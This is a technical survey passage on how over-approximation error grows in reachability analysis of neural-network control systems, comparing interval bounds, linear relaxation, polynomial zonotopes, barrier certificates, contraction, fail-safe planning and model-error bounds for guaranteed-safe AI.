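At each time step, the neural network takes the state x(k) as input and outputs a control u(k), such as a steering angle, and the system moves to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to every entry. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Over-approximation error can build up through the layers within a time step, and from one step to the next through the control loop.

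### Growth through the layers

Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to bound a network's output, encloses the result of every layer in a box. A weight matrix A multiplies the box widths by |A|, as with repeated boxing over time.

Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, calculated how fast the boxes grow in an idealised network. Every layer has n neurons, no activation function and a random orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves lengths. Each row of such a matrix is a random vector of length 1. For large n, the absolute values of its entries average about √(2/(πn)), so the n of them add up to about √(2n/π). If the input box has equal sides, the widths after k layers have grown by a factor of about

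(√(2n/π))ᵏ

The exact box around the final output is about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input, however many layers there are, because a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. With 100 neurons per layer, this factor is about 8. After six layers, the computed box is about 258,000 times as wide as the input, compared with about 8 times for the exact box. The factor of 8 for random weights is close to the worst case for length-preserving matrices, which is √n, or 10 here.

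The theorem does not cover trained networks with activation functions. Krukowski and colleagues chose orthogonal matrices because they are a natural starting point for training. ReLU halves an interval centred on zero, but the width would still grow by a factor of about 4 per layer. Training can reduce this growth more than ReLU does. Interval bounds work reasonably well on networks trained to keep the bounds narrow, but they fail on networks trained in the ordinary way.

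*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows this failure in a network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons each, which classified handwritten digits with 97.1 percent accuracy. Xie and Alanwar let image brightness vary by up to 0.3 and contrast by up to 30 percent, then tried to prove that the classification would not change. Interval bounds could not prove this for any of the 60 test digits, even at the smallest fraction of the range tested. Polynomial zonotopes, which carry the two unknowns through all the layers, proved it over the full contrast range for 52 digits with Taylor polynomials and 58 with Chebyshev polynomials (explained later in this section).

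### Linear bounds on the network

Krukowski and colleagues adapted two older methods for reducing the wrapping effect, affine arithmetic and a version of Lohner's QR method. Both carry a set through a matrix multiplication exactly, so only the activation functions add new error. The two methods gave bounds of similar width, but affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks.

Linear relaxation also handles the matrices exactly. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses it, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier places each activation function between two straight lines. It then combines the lines from all layers into one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on the output, both in terms of the network's input. It inserts the input intervals only at the end, so terms that depend on the same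 input can cancel first.

On [−1, 1], the function ReLU(x) − 0.5x equals |x|/2, so its exact range is [0, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [−0.5, 0.5] = [−0.5, 1.5]. Linear relaxation bounds ReLU(x) between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting 0.5x from both lines leaves 0 and 0.5, which is the exact range. The result depends on the choice of lines, since the line 0 is also a valid lower bound for ReLU(x) but gives a final lower bound of −0.5 instead of 0.

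A neuron whose input interval [α, β] does not include zero adds no error, because ReLU is a straight line there. Otherwise, the tightest linear bounds form a triangle with area −αβ/2, which is 0.5 for [−1, 1] and 0.05 for [−0.1, 1]. Narrower input sets reduce the error because fewer neurons have intervals that include zero, and the triangles for those that do are smaller. If the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the input and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics card.

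### Losing the link between state and control

A proof can fail even with exact bounds on the network's output if the analyst treats that output as independent of the state. Suppose a system follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) and the controller sets u(k) = −0.5x(k). The new state is 0.5x(k), so the width of the true set halves at every step. If the analyst computes an interval for u and adds it to the interval for x, the widths add, and the computed set becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step. This is the dependency problem again, because u depends on x.

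Stronger corrections make the true set shrink faster and the computed set grow faster:

| Control rule | True width after ten steps | Computed width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.1x | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| u = −0.5x | 0.001 | 58 |
| u = −0.9x | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

The widths are multiples of the starting width. Stabilising controllers work by counteracting the state, so the proof has to account for this cancellation.

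Linear bounds can preserve it. Suppose the analyst proves that the network's output always lies within e of −0.5x. Then x + u lies within e of 0.5x, and the radius of the computed set obeys

r(k+1) = 0.5·r(k) + e

If each step halves the radius r of the reachable set and over-approximation then adds a fixed error e, the radius settles at 2e instead of growing without bound. In practice, e usually depends on the size of the set. If e = c·r for a constant c, each step multiplies the radius by 0.5 + c, so the set still shrinks as long as c is below 0.5.

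Li and colleagues get these bounds by treating the controller and the system as a single computation graph, a diagram of elementary operations that feed into one another. The program bounds f(x, u) directly as a function of x, without first enclosing u in a separate box. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes also preserve the link between the state and the control by writing both in terms of shared variables.

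### One step at a time or several at once

Wrapping still occurs if the analyst boxes the new state after each step, even when the link between state and control is preserved. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in calling this step-by-step method concrete analysis. In symbolic analysis, the analyst writes out the equations for several steps and finds the smallest and largest possible value of each variable at the end, without boxing the states in between. For the rotating square, one symbolic calculation over a full turn gives the exact box instead of one 16 times too wide.

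Symbolic analysis requires solving a larger optimisation problem. Akinwande and colleagues encode the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative needs one such variable. If there are N of these neurons at each of k steps, the program has kN of these variables and up to 2^(kN) combinations of their values. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations, but the worst case grows exponentially with the horizon.

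A compromise is to run symbolic analysis over short blocks of steps and box the state only between blocks. If each boxing widened the set by a factor of 1.5, boxing after each of 50 steps would make the final set about 600 million times too wide, while boxing after every tenth step would make it 7.6 times too wide.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids re-boxing entirely for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The method stores a set of pairs, each with a starting state and the state it leads to, and uses similar pairs to link the network's memory to its current input. It represents these sets as hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with added constraints and some coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. These two-valued coefficients let one hybrid zonotope describe a set made of many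 separate pieces, so the result is exact for ReLU networks.

Zhang and Xu's test system has two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. One recurrent network with 4 memory units replaces the carts' equations, and another with 8 acts as the controller. The exact sets needed 3 two-valued coefficients at the second time step and 9 at the fifth, which allows up to 512 combinations. Users can cap the number of coefficients, in which case the method treats the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and uses linear bounds for the others. A cap of 2 gave visibly larger sets. Zhang and Xu report no running times. Because a trained network replaces the carts' equations, the proof applies to that network and not directly to the carts.

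### Working from both ends

Akinwande and colleagues also shorten the calculation by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Their strategy, FABRIC, computes the states reachable in the first F steps and then the states from which the system could enter the unsafe set in the last B steps. If no forward set intersects the unsafe set, and the last forward set intersects none of the backward sets, the system is safe over the full F + B steps.

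Proving that the system reaches its goal instead requires an inner approximation of the backward set, containing only states that are certain to get there. Inner approximations are harder to compute. For an aircraft model with six variables, the best inner box five steps before the goal had less than a thousandth of the goal's volume. An earlier sampling method failed on the same problem even with 50 million samples, which is only enough for a grid with about 19 points per variable.

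Backward analysis starts with the whole range of states in which the system is supposed to operate, rather than a small starting set, and eliminates those that cannot lead to the target. For the aircraft, an earlier tool's five-step backward set covered 63 percent of this range, partly because the solver often ran out of time. Akinwande and colleagues use each backward set as the range for a new calculation, which gives tighter bounds on the network and the equations of motion. Repeating this reduced the set to about 0.02 percent of the original range. With the largest controller, it was also faster, taking 627 seconds instead of 2,257.

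FABRIC was tested on three problems from the neural-control category of ARCH-COMP, using custom controllers trained to imitate an optimisation-based one. TORA is a model of a cart. The table compares FABRIC with forward analysis alone, which proves both safety and arrival at the goal in a single run. FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so each of its times in the table is the sum of both runs.

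| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | Forward only, seconds | FABRIC, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 50 | 20 | 2 | 17 |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 200 | 20 | 3 | 26 |
| Car | 4 | 250 | 50 | 1,303 | 573 |
| Car | 4 | 1,000 | 50 | 2,928 | 793 |
| Aircraft | 6 | 3 × 32 | 10 | 6,980 | 12,366 |
| Aircraft | 6 | 3 × 128 | 10 | 7,223 | 14,841 |

FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on the car, which had the longest horizon. It divided the 50 steps into four symbolic blocks of ten, one of seven, and three backward steps. On the aircraft it was faster only for the safety proof, which took 4,182 seconds with the largest network. The inner approximations slowed the proof of arrival.

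For the aircraft, using four times as many neurons per layer added only 3 percent to the forward running time. The aircraft's 10 steps took longer to compute than the car's 50, probably because the aircraft has two more variables and more complicated equations.

In the car problem, the published operating range for speed is −1 to 1, but the car starts at about 1.5. This may be a misprint. If the program did use that range, the backward calculation could have missed unsafe states.

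### Curved bounds for smooth controllers

Some controllers use smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. For these, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, bound the whole network with one quadratic formula instead of bounding each neuron separately. If the input moves from a central point c by δ, the output f satisfies

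f(c + δ) ≤ f(c) + g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + (L/6)·‖δ‖³

g is the gradient at c, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and L is an upper bound on how fast H can change. The main contribution is a way to compute L layer by layer. The method applies the formula to the controller and the system together, which preserves the dependence between state and control.

The test system was a quadrotor drone with six state variables and linear equations of motion. Its controller had two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the horizon was ten steps, or one second. The analysis was concrete, since at each step the program split the current set until its bounds were within a chosen tolerance, then enclosed the result in a rotated rectangular box.

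| Tolerance | Method | Pieces | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | slopes only | 908,000 | 320 |
| 0.01 | slopes and second derivatives | 120,000 | 109 |
| 0.001 | slopes only | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | slopes and second derivatives | 435,000 | 531 |

Using second derivatives cut the number of pieces by a factor of 7.6 at the looser tolerance but only 3.7 at the tighter one, where it saved almost no time. This is unexpected because the cubic error term should matter least on small pieces. One possible reason is that the program finds the largest value of each term separately. The terms may reach their largest values at different points, which leaves an excess proportional to the square of the piece's width.

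Xie and Alanwar keep polynomial zonotopes but change the polynomials. A Taylor polynomial matches a function closely around one point. A Chebyshev polynomial matches it at points spread across the whole interval, which suits wide sets better. Sigmoid, another S-shaped activation function, has a Taylor series at zero that converges only for inputs between −π and π. On [−4, 4], raising the degree makes the Taylor polynomial worse:

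| Degree | Largest error, Taylor | Largest error, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The steeper the sigmoid, the narrower the range in which its Taylor series converges. This range is narrowest around the middle of the curve, where a controller switches from one action to another.

Xie and Alanwar found that the choice of polynomial made no difference on two published ARCH-COMP problems, TORA over ten control steps and a model of one car keeping its distance from another. They proved the required properties with both kinds of polynomial, and the resulting sets agreed to eight significant digits because the starting sets were so narrow.

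They then enlarged TORA's starting box. With a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version could complete the ten steps from a box up to 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev version could do so from a box up to 102 times as wide. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times. The Taylor version failed abruptly near its limit. With the sigmoid controller and a box 82 times the published width, the two computed sets differed by at most 10 percent through step 5, but the Taylor set was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev set at step 9 and had blown up by step 10.

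The horizon a proof could cover also depended on the starting width. At 40 times the published width, every method passed 640 control steps with the sigmoid controller. At 52 times, the Taylor version failed after 32 steps and the Chebyshev version after 40. The earlier linearisation example had the same kind of threshold.

Better polynomials did not remove the wrapping effect. In a two-variable system with a sigmoid switch, the true set eventually shrank to a point, but at high degrees both the Taylor and Chebyshev versions blew up once the computed box was about 1 wide. Xie and Alanwar traced this to how the program encloses part of the set in a new box at every step, and suggest Lohner's QR method as a remedy. Their comparison also depended heavily on how tightly they bounded the polynomials' errors. When they tightened the Taylor error bounds, the Chebyshev advantage in several control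 problems fell from 33–38 percent to 9–22 percent.

### What the largest verified cases have in common

The FABRIC and quadrotor proofs cover at most six state variables and 50 steps. The 640-step runs had only four variables, and they succeeded because the computed set stayed below the width at which it would blow up.

The starting sets are small compared with the range in which the systems operate. FABRIC's aircraft starts in a box 0.5 wide in each orientation variable and 0.2 wide in each rotation rate. About 590 million such boxes would fit in its operating range, so we can infer little about the others from a proof for one of them. Disturbances are also small or absent. The aircraft has none, and the car's only disturbance changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001.

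The controllers usually make the proof easier, too. Most of them imitate optimisation-based controllers that steer the system towards a target, which tends to draw nearby states together. The proof can therefore succeed despite some growth from over-approximation, provided the method preserves the dependence of the control on the state.

The size of the network is less of an obstacle than the number of uncertain variables. FABRIC handled a car controller with 1,000 hidden neurons, but the car had only four state variables. Xie and Alanwar's digit classifier had 1,200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, but the inputs depended on just two unknowns, brightness and contrast. Letting every pixel vary separately would have required 784 unknowns, which their program's way of storing polynomials could not handle.

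All of these control proofs also use discrete-time models, so they do not cover the states between steps. Xie and Alanwar explain how to extend their proof to continuous motion by adding a bound on the numerical solver's error and an enclosure of the states within each step, but their experiments include neither.

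## Safety proofs that do not follow the whole horizon

Every method described so far computes a new set for each time step, so more error can accumulate over a longer horizon. Some proofs avoid this by checking a condition that stays true forever once it holds. Others repeat a short calculation, starting each time from a new measurement.

### Invariant sets

An invariant set is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside, whatever the disturbances do. Consider the rule

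x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ 0.1

If |x(k)| ≤ 1, then |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. This one-step check proves that a state starting between −1 and 1 stays there forever.

The invariance check still succeeds if the over-approximation error is no larger than the check's margin. When |x| ≤ r, the next state has magnitude at most 0.9r + 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1(r − 1). For r = 2 the margin is 0.1, so a method that overestimates the next state by up to 0.1 still proves that the interval is invariant. The error cannot compound, because the argument for every later step starts from the same interval.

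A bounded interval can be invariant only if the system pulls states back at least as strongly as the disturbances push them out. If the factor 0.9 were 1 or more, no bounded interval would be invariant. Invariant sets also cannot prove safety that is only temporary. Suppose the limit is |x| ≤ 0.95 and the system starts at 0. After k steps the state can be anywhere within 1 − 0.9ᵏ of zero, so a step-by-step calculation can prove that it stays within the limit for 28 steps, though it may exceed the limit at step 29.

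Ben Makhlouf, Hänsch and Kowalewski state in *Comparison of Reachability Methods for Uncertain Linear Time-Invariant Systems* that stable linear systems with bounded inputs always have an invariant ellipsoid, which a single n × n matrix describes. Convex optimisation can find one, but only after the user fixes a parameter by trial and error. For a nine-variable model of a line of vehicles, they had to search extensively for a parameter value that gave the optimisation any solution. Ellipsoids are also usually looser than sets computed step by step, whose error tends to zero as the time step shrinks.

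Bounding all the powers of the system matrix at once also covers an unlimited horizon. In the example above, the initial state contributes 0.9ᵏ·x(0) after k steps, and 0.9ᵏ always lies between 0 and 1. The disturbances add at most 0.1·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1. For initial states in [−1, 1], this gives |x| ≤ 2 at every step. The bound is twice as wide as necessary because it adds the maximum of each contribution, even though the initial state's contribution shrinks as the disturbances accumulate.

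*Unbounded-Time Analysis of Guarded LTI Systems with Inputs by Abstract Acceleration*, by Cattaruzza, Abate and colleagues, applies this idea to linear systems with many variables. On a model of a convoy of cars, the running time rose from 4 milliseconds with 3 variables to 56 seconds with 96, increasing roughly tenfold with each of the last three doublings in the number of variables. On a small version of the model, the method computed bounds for all time in 5 milliseconds, while a support-function calculation took 195 milliseconds to cover 300 steps. The faster method gave a range for a car's speed that was about 8 percent wider.

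### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. For a continuous system without disturbances, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions:

1. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
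3. Wherever B(x) = 0, the system's motion makes B decrease.

To become unsafe, a run would have to take B from zero or below to a positive value, crossing B = 0 on the way up. The third condition rules out this crossing, so the states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an invariant set.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, work through a case with two variables. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states lie within 1 of the point (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller together with a certificate equivalent to

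B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1

The first two conditions hold because the unit circle encloses every starting state and no unsafe ones. The third needs checking only on the circle itself, where B falls at a rate of at least 0.3. The proof does not compute the system's state at any later time.

To check this example, Cao and colleagues first used SMT solvers, programs that search for a counterexample to a formula and can prove that none exists. The third condition contains a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and Lean accepted the third attempt.

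On 105 such problems, the system found and verified certificates for 81 (77 percent), compared with 60 percent when the model had one attempt and no feedback. For 22 of the 81, SMT solvers alone could not verify every condition.

### The search for a certificate

A certificate proves safety regardless of the length of the horizon, but someone has to find a suitable B, and this can still get harder as the number of variables grows. The conditions on B must hold over whole regions of an n-dimensional space, so checking them means bounding the range of functions over those regions, which is NP-hard in general. Failing to find a B does not show that the system is unsafe.

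Sum-of-squares methods search for a polynomial B. They prove that a polynomial is never negative by using a form of convex optimisation to write it as a sum of squares of other polynomials. For degree 2d in n variables, the optimisation uses a matrix with (n + d)!/(n!·d!) rows. At degree 4, the matrix has 45 rows for 8 variables and 5,151 for 100. At a fixed degree, the number of rows grows polynomially with n, but still fast enough to limit the method in practice. The search can also miss a valid certificate, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

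Neural methods train a network to serve as B. The tool FOSSIL trains on sample states, checks the result with a separate verifier, and trains again if the check fails. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead push zonotopes through the network during training, so that a training loss of zero is itself a proof. They compared both with PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool. Times are averages in seconds over ten runs, which all succeeded unless the table gives a success rate:

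| System | Variables | PRoTECT | FOSSIL | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear family | 4 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Linear family | 6 | 7.7 | 12.2 (70%) | 3.1 |
| Linear family | 8 | 67.8 | 47.7 (80%) | 1.0 |
| Non-polynomial family | 3 | not supported | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Non-polynomial family | 9 | not supported | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Exponential | 2 | not supported | 0.1 | 19.0 |

PRoTECT's computation time rose about ninefold with every two extra variables. Set-based training shows no such trend, and its slowest case had only two variables. Up to nine variables, its computation time seems to depend more on the complexity of the equations than on their number.

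These results do not establish that the method scales much further. Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that the work per training step is polynomial in the dimension, but it also depends on the number of pieces needed to cover the surface B = 0. Their program finds those pieces by splitting the state space, and their number can grow exponentially with dimension. The perfect success rates also depend on choosing a suitable network for each problem. In further tests, a single-layer network never succeeded on the two-variable Exponential system under any of the splitting settings tried.

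For the checking stage, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU network is a valid certificate, so the condition itself causes no false alarms. The paper reports that its gains over earlier verifiers are largest in high dimensions.

In this field, "high-dimensional" often means as few as five variables. Cao and colleagues collected 233 problems from earlier work, and 29 of them had five or more variables. After they removed duplicates and near-duplicates, seven of those were left. They added new problems to bring the number to 25, and argue that earlier test sets reflected what solvers could handle more than what engineers need.

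### Contraction

A system contracts if any two runs with the same disturbances approach each other at a known rate. This means μ is negative in the growth limit e^(μT) from the first section. An analyst can then compute one approximate run and draw a ball around it large enough to contain the true states.

Suppose the initial error is e(0) and the calculation adds new error at a rate of at most ε per unit of time. The error after time T satisfies

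e(T) ≤ e^(μT)·e(0) + ε·(e^(μT) − 1)/μ

or, when μ = 0, e(T) ≤ e(0) + ε·T. With e(0) and ε both equal to 0.001, the bounds are:

| Rate μ | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 242 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

A negative rate makes the error level off at ε/|μ|, a zero rate lets it grow linearly with time, and a positive rate allows exponential growth. ε can include disturbances that differ between runs. In the discrete example above, each step multiplies the distance from zero by 0.9 and adds at most 0.1, so the bound settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the edge of the invariant interval.

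The rate μ depends on how the analyst measures distance. Rotation preserves straight-line distance, so μ = 0 and a disc around a computed run does not grow. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, the balls are boxes, and a rotation of one radian per unit of time has μ = 1. This allows growth by a factor of e^(2π) over a full turn, the same factor that repeated boxing approaches as its steps become smaller.

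A poor choice of distance can hide contraction altogether. In the system

dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y

every run converges to zero, yet in ordinary distance the best rate that holds everywhere is μ = 4. Counting differences in y twenty times as heavily as differences in x lowers it to −0.75. Converting between the two distances can enlarge the bound by a factor of up to 20, but only once.

So the analyst again has to find a certificate, in this case a suitable measure of distance, called a contraction metric, which exists only if the system is stable enough. Manganaris and colleagues list contraction metrics and barrier functions among the certificates that researchers train neural networks to provide.

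### Eijgenraam's theorem

Even without contraction, a proof can in principle reach any fixed horizon. Neumaier describes a theorem by Eijgenraam showing that an algorithm similar to Lohner's can enclose a set of runs over any chosen time if the starting set is narrow enough. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and natural conditions related to the runs existing for that long.

If widths grow like e^(μT) and the final width must be at most δ, the starting width can be at most δ·e^(−μT), even if the method adds no error. For μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 10, 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ at T = 30 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ at T = 100. If the variable is a position in metres, the limit at T = 30 is smaller than a proton.

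A computer can store such narrow sets with about 0.43 extra decimal digits per unit of time. The extra digits do not help if the starting state comes from a measurement. Dividing a realistic starting set into pieces this narrow does not help much either, because at T = 10, covering a six-dimensional box with sides of length 1 would take about 10³⁸ pieces.

Neumaier calls Eijgenraam's work very important and suggests extending it to include rounding errors.

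### A verified fallback at every step

A running system can measure its state repeatedly, so a safety proof need not predict the distant future from the first measurement. This matters for self-driving cars, because a car travelling freely at any speed from 0 to 13.9 metres per second could be anywhere along a stretch of road about 70 metres long after 5 seconds and 830 metres long after a minute. The true reachable set grows this much, so a better set representation would not reduce the growth. Pek, Koschi and Althoff warn in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that over long horizons such sets can block the whole road.

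Their remedy is to let the car act only while it has a verified way to reach safety. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, develop the method and test it on a real car. In each planning cycle:

1. Any planner proposes a path.
2. The program computes every position that other road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
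3. It finds how far the car can follow the proposed path and still escape, and plans a fallback from that point, such as braking to a stop or swerving into another lane.
4. If the path up to that point and the fallback are both safe, the car may start on the path. Otherwise it continues with the last verified plan, including its fallback.

The proof works by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In each later cycle it either adopts a new verified plan or keeps the old one. The old plan is still safe because the earlier prediction covered everything other road users could legally do.

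Each fallback must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Behind another vehicle, a sufficient condition is a gap of at least

v²/(2a) − v′²/(2a′) + v·t

where v and a are the car's speed and braking deceleration, v′ and a′ are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the reaction time. The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. If both travel at 13.9 metres per second, the car can brake at 4 m/s², the vehicle ahead can brake at 5 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the gap must be at least 9 metres. This one inequality replaces an unlimited sequence of sets.

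*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that the time needed to reach safety sets the horizon. Braking to a stop from 13.9 m/s at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5 seconds. Gentler braking is more comfortable but requires a longer prediction, which enlarges the forbidden regions.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW, and the car stayed safe in all of them. The hazards were staged, with foam dummies and simulated movements. In one experiment, they used a planner that chose random speeds, ignored obstacles and made the car swerve from side to side. The verifier took over and stopped the car in front of a foam dummy. In the three scenarios they describe in detail, each check took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

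To see how often the system would intervene in dense traffic, they applied it afterwards to recordings of a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, but each fallback covered only 5 seconds. In the drive with the most interventions, the program verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations. Pek and Althoff examined the other 101:

| Reason for intervening | Cases | Their judgement |
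|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian entering the road | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | unnecessary |
| Solver error | 14 | unnecessary |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | unnecessary |

Unnecessary interventions made up about 0.9 percent of all checks, and the longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds. The system never controlled the car on these drives, so the figures do not show how other drivers would have reacted to it.

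The guarantee holds only if the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, the limits on how others can move are correct, and the car follows its planned path closely enough. Other road users must also obey the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others behave lawfully.

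The method does not require the planner to be trustworthy or even understandable. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the method with a language model that suggests driving actions. The program goes through the suggestions until it finds one it can verify, and computes fallbacks in parallel.

This approach works only if the system can always reach a safe state. A car can usually stop within seconds, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so it needs a safe flight pattern it can maintain instead. The proof also does not guarantee that the system achieves its goal, since it would hold for a car that stays parked.

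### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a large system into parts and proves a bound for each part by assuming bounds on its neighbours. Take two coupled variables:

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + c·y(k) + w₁(k)

y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k) + c·x(k) + w₂(k)

Both disturbances are at most 0.1 in size. If c = 0.4 and |x| and |y| are at most 1 now, the next |x| is at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, and the same holds for |y|. Each proof assumes the bound that the other guarantees. This isn't circular, because both bounds hold at the start and each guarantee for the next step relies only on assumptions about the current step.

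This way, the work can grow with the number of parts instead of exponentially with the total number of variables. A network of 1,000 such variables, each linked to four others, needs 1,000 small checks. But the coupling must be weak. To keep every variable within 1, the four links together can contribute at most 0.4, so each coefficient can be at most 0.1. If every variable were linked to all 999 others, each coefficient could be at most about 0.0004.

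Strong coupling can defeat the method even when the whole system is stable. Change the rules to

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + 0.6·y(k) + w₁(k)

y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k) − 0.6·x(k) + w₂(k)

The spectral radius is 0.78, so the system contracts in the long run. But bounding each variable separately loses the effect of the minus sign. If both variables are at most r in absolute value, the proof for each can guarantee only a bound of 1.1r + 0.1 at the next step. That is always more than r, so no value of r gives a bound that can be shown to hold from one step to the next. The same gap between ρ(A) and ρ(|A|) causes wrapping.

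For some linear systems, a change of coordinates removes the coupling completely. Ben Makhlouf and colleagues use this to split a stable system into blocks, usually of one or two variables, and find an invariant set for each. Some over-approximation remains if the blocks share inputs. In one of their two-variable examples, the smallest invariant box has an area of 32, compared with about 20 for the true reachable set.

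## Error growth in bounds on AI plans

Engineers usually have good equations for a filter or a car. Nobody has such equations for the surroundings of a household robot or of a program that places orders online, so a safety proof about its plans must begin with a model of those surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework for such proofs with three components:

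- a world model, which predicts how the AI system's outputs affect its environment
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate those effects. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

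| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

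At levels 1 to 3, neither testing nor expert review proves a limit on the model's error. At level 4, the model is itself an over-approximation, so missing detail makes the computed sets larger but does not invalidate the proof. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. In reachability analysis, each person acts as a disturbance that enlarges the computed set at every step.

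Some specifications can be checked one step at a time, such as the requirement that a login system reject wrong credentials. Others require a longer calculation. If a robot plans 100 actions in a kitchen and must never spill hot liquid on anyone, the safety of the fiftieth action depends on where the first 49 have left the robot, the pan and the people nearby. The verifier therefore needs a set containing every possible state before each action, which is a reachability bound over 100 steps. An invariant set or a verified fallback can replace this calculation where one exists.

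### Model error at every step

Let f be the true transition rule and g the model's version of it. Suppose that for every state and action, f and g give next states at most ε apart. Suppose also that f has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart after the same action.

If the true state is x and the predicted state is y, the next error is

g(y) − f(x) = [g(y) − f(y)] + [f(y) − f(x)]

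The first bracket is the model's new error, which is at most ε. The second is the old error carried forward by the system, which is at most L·e(k). In the worst case,

e(k+1) = L·e(k) + ε

Starting from e(0) = 0, this gives

e(H) = ε·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or ε·H if L = 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this kind for probabilistic models, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the version above. With ε = 0.001, the bounds are:

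| Steps | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.01 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 346 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 2,096 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

When L is above 1, a more accurate model extends the horizon much less. Halving ε adds only about ln 2/ln L steps, which is 14 steps for L = 1.05. If the plan can tolerate an error of 1, the bound stays within that tolerance for 80 steps with ε = 0.001 and 94 steps with ε = 0.0005. Reducing ε a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 0.000001, extends the horizon to only 221 steps. With L = 1, by comparison, halving ε from 0.001 doubles the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

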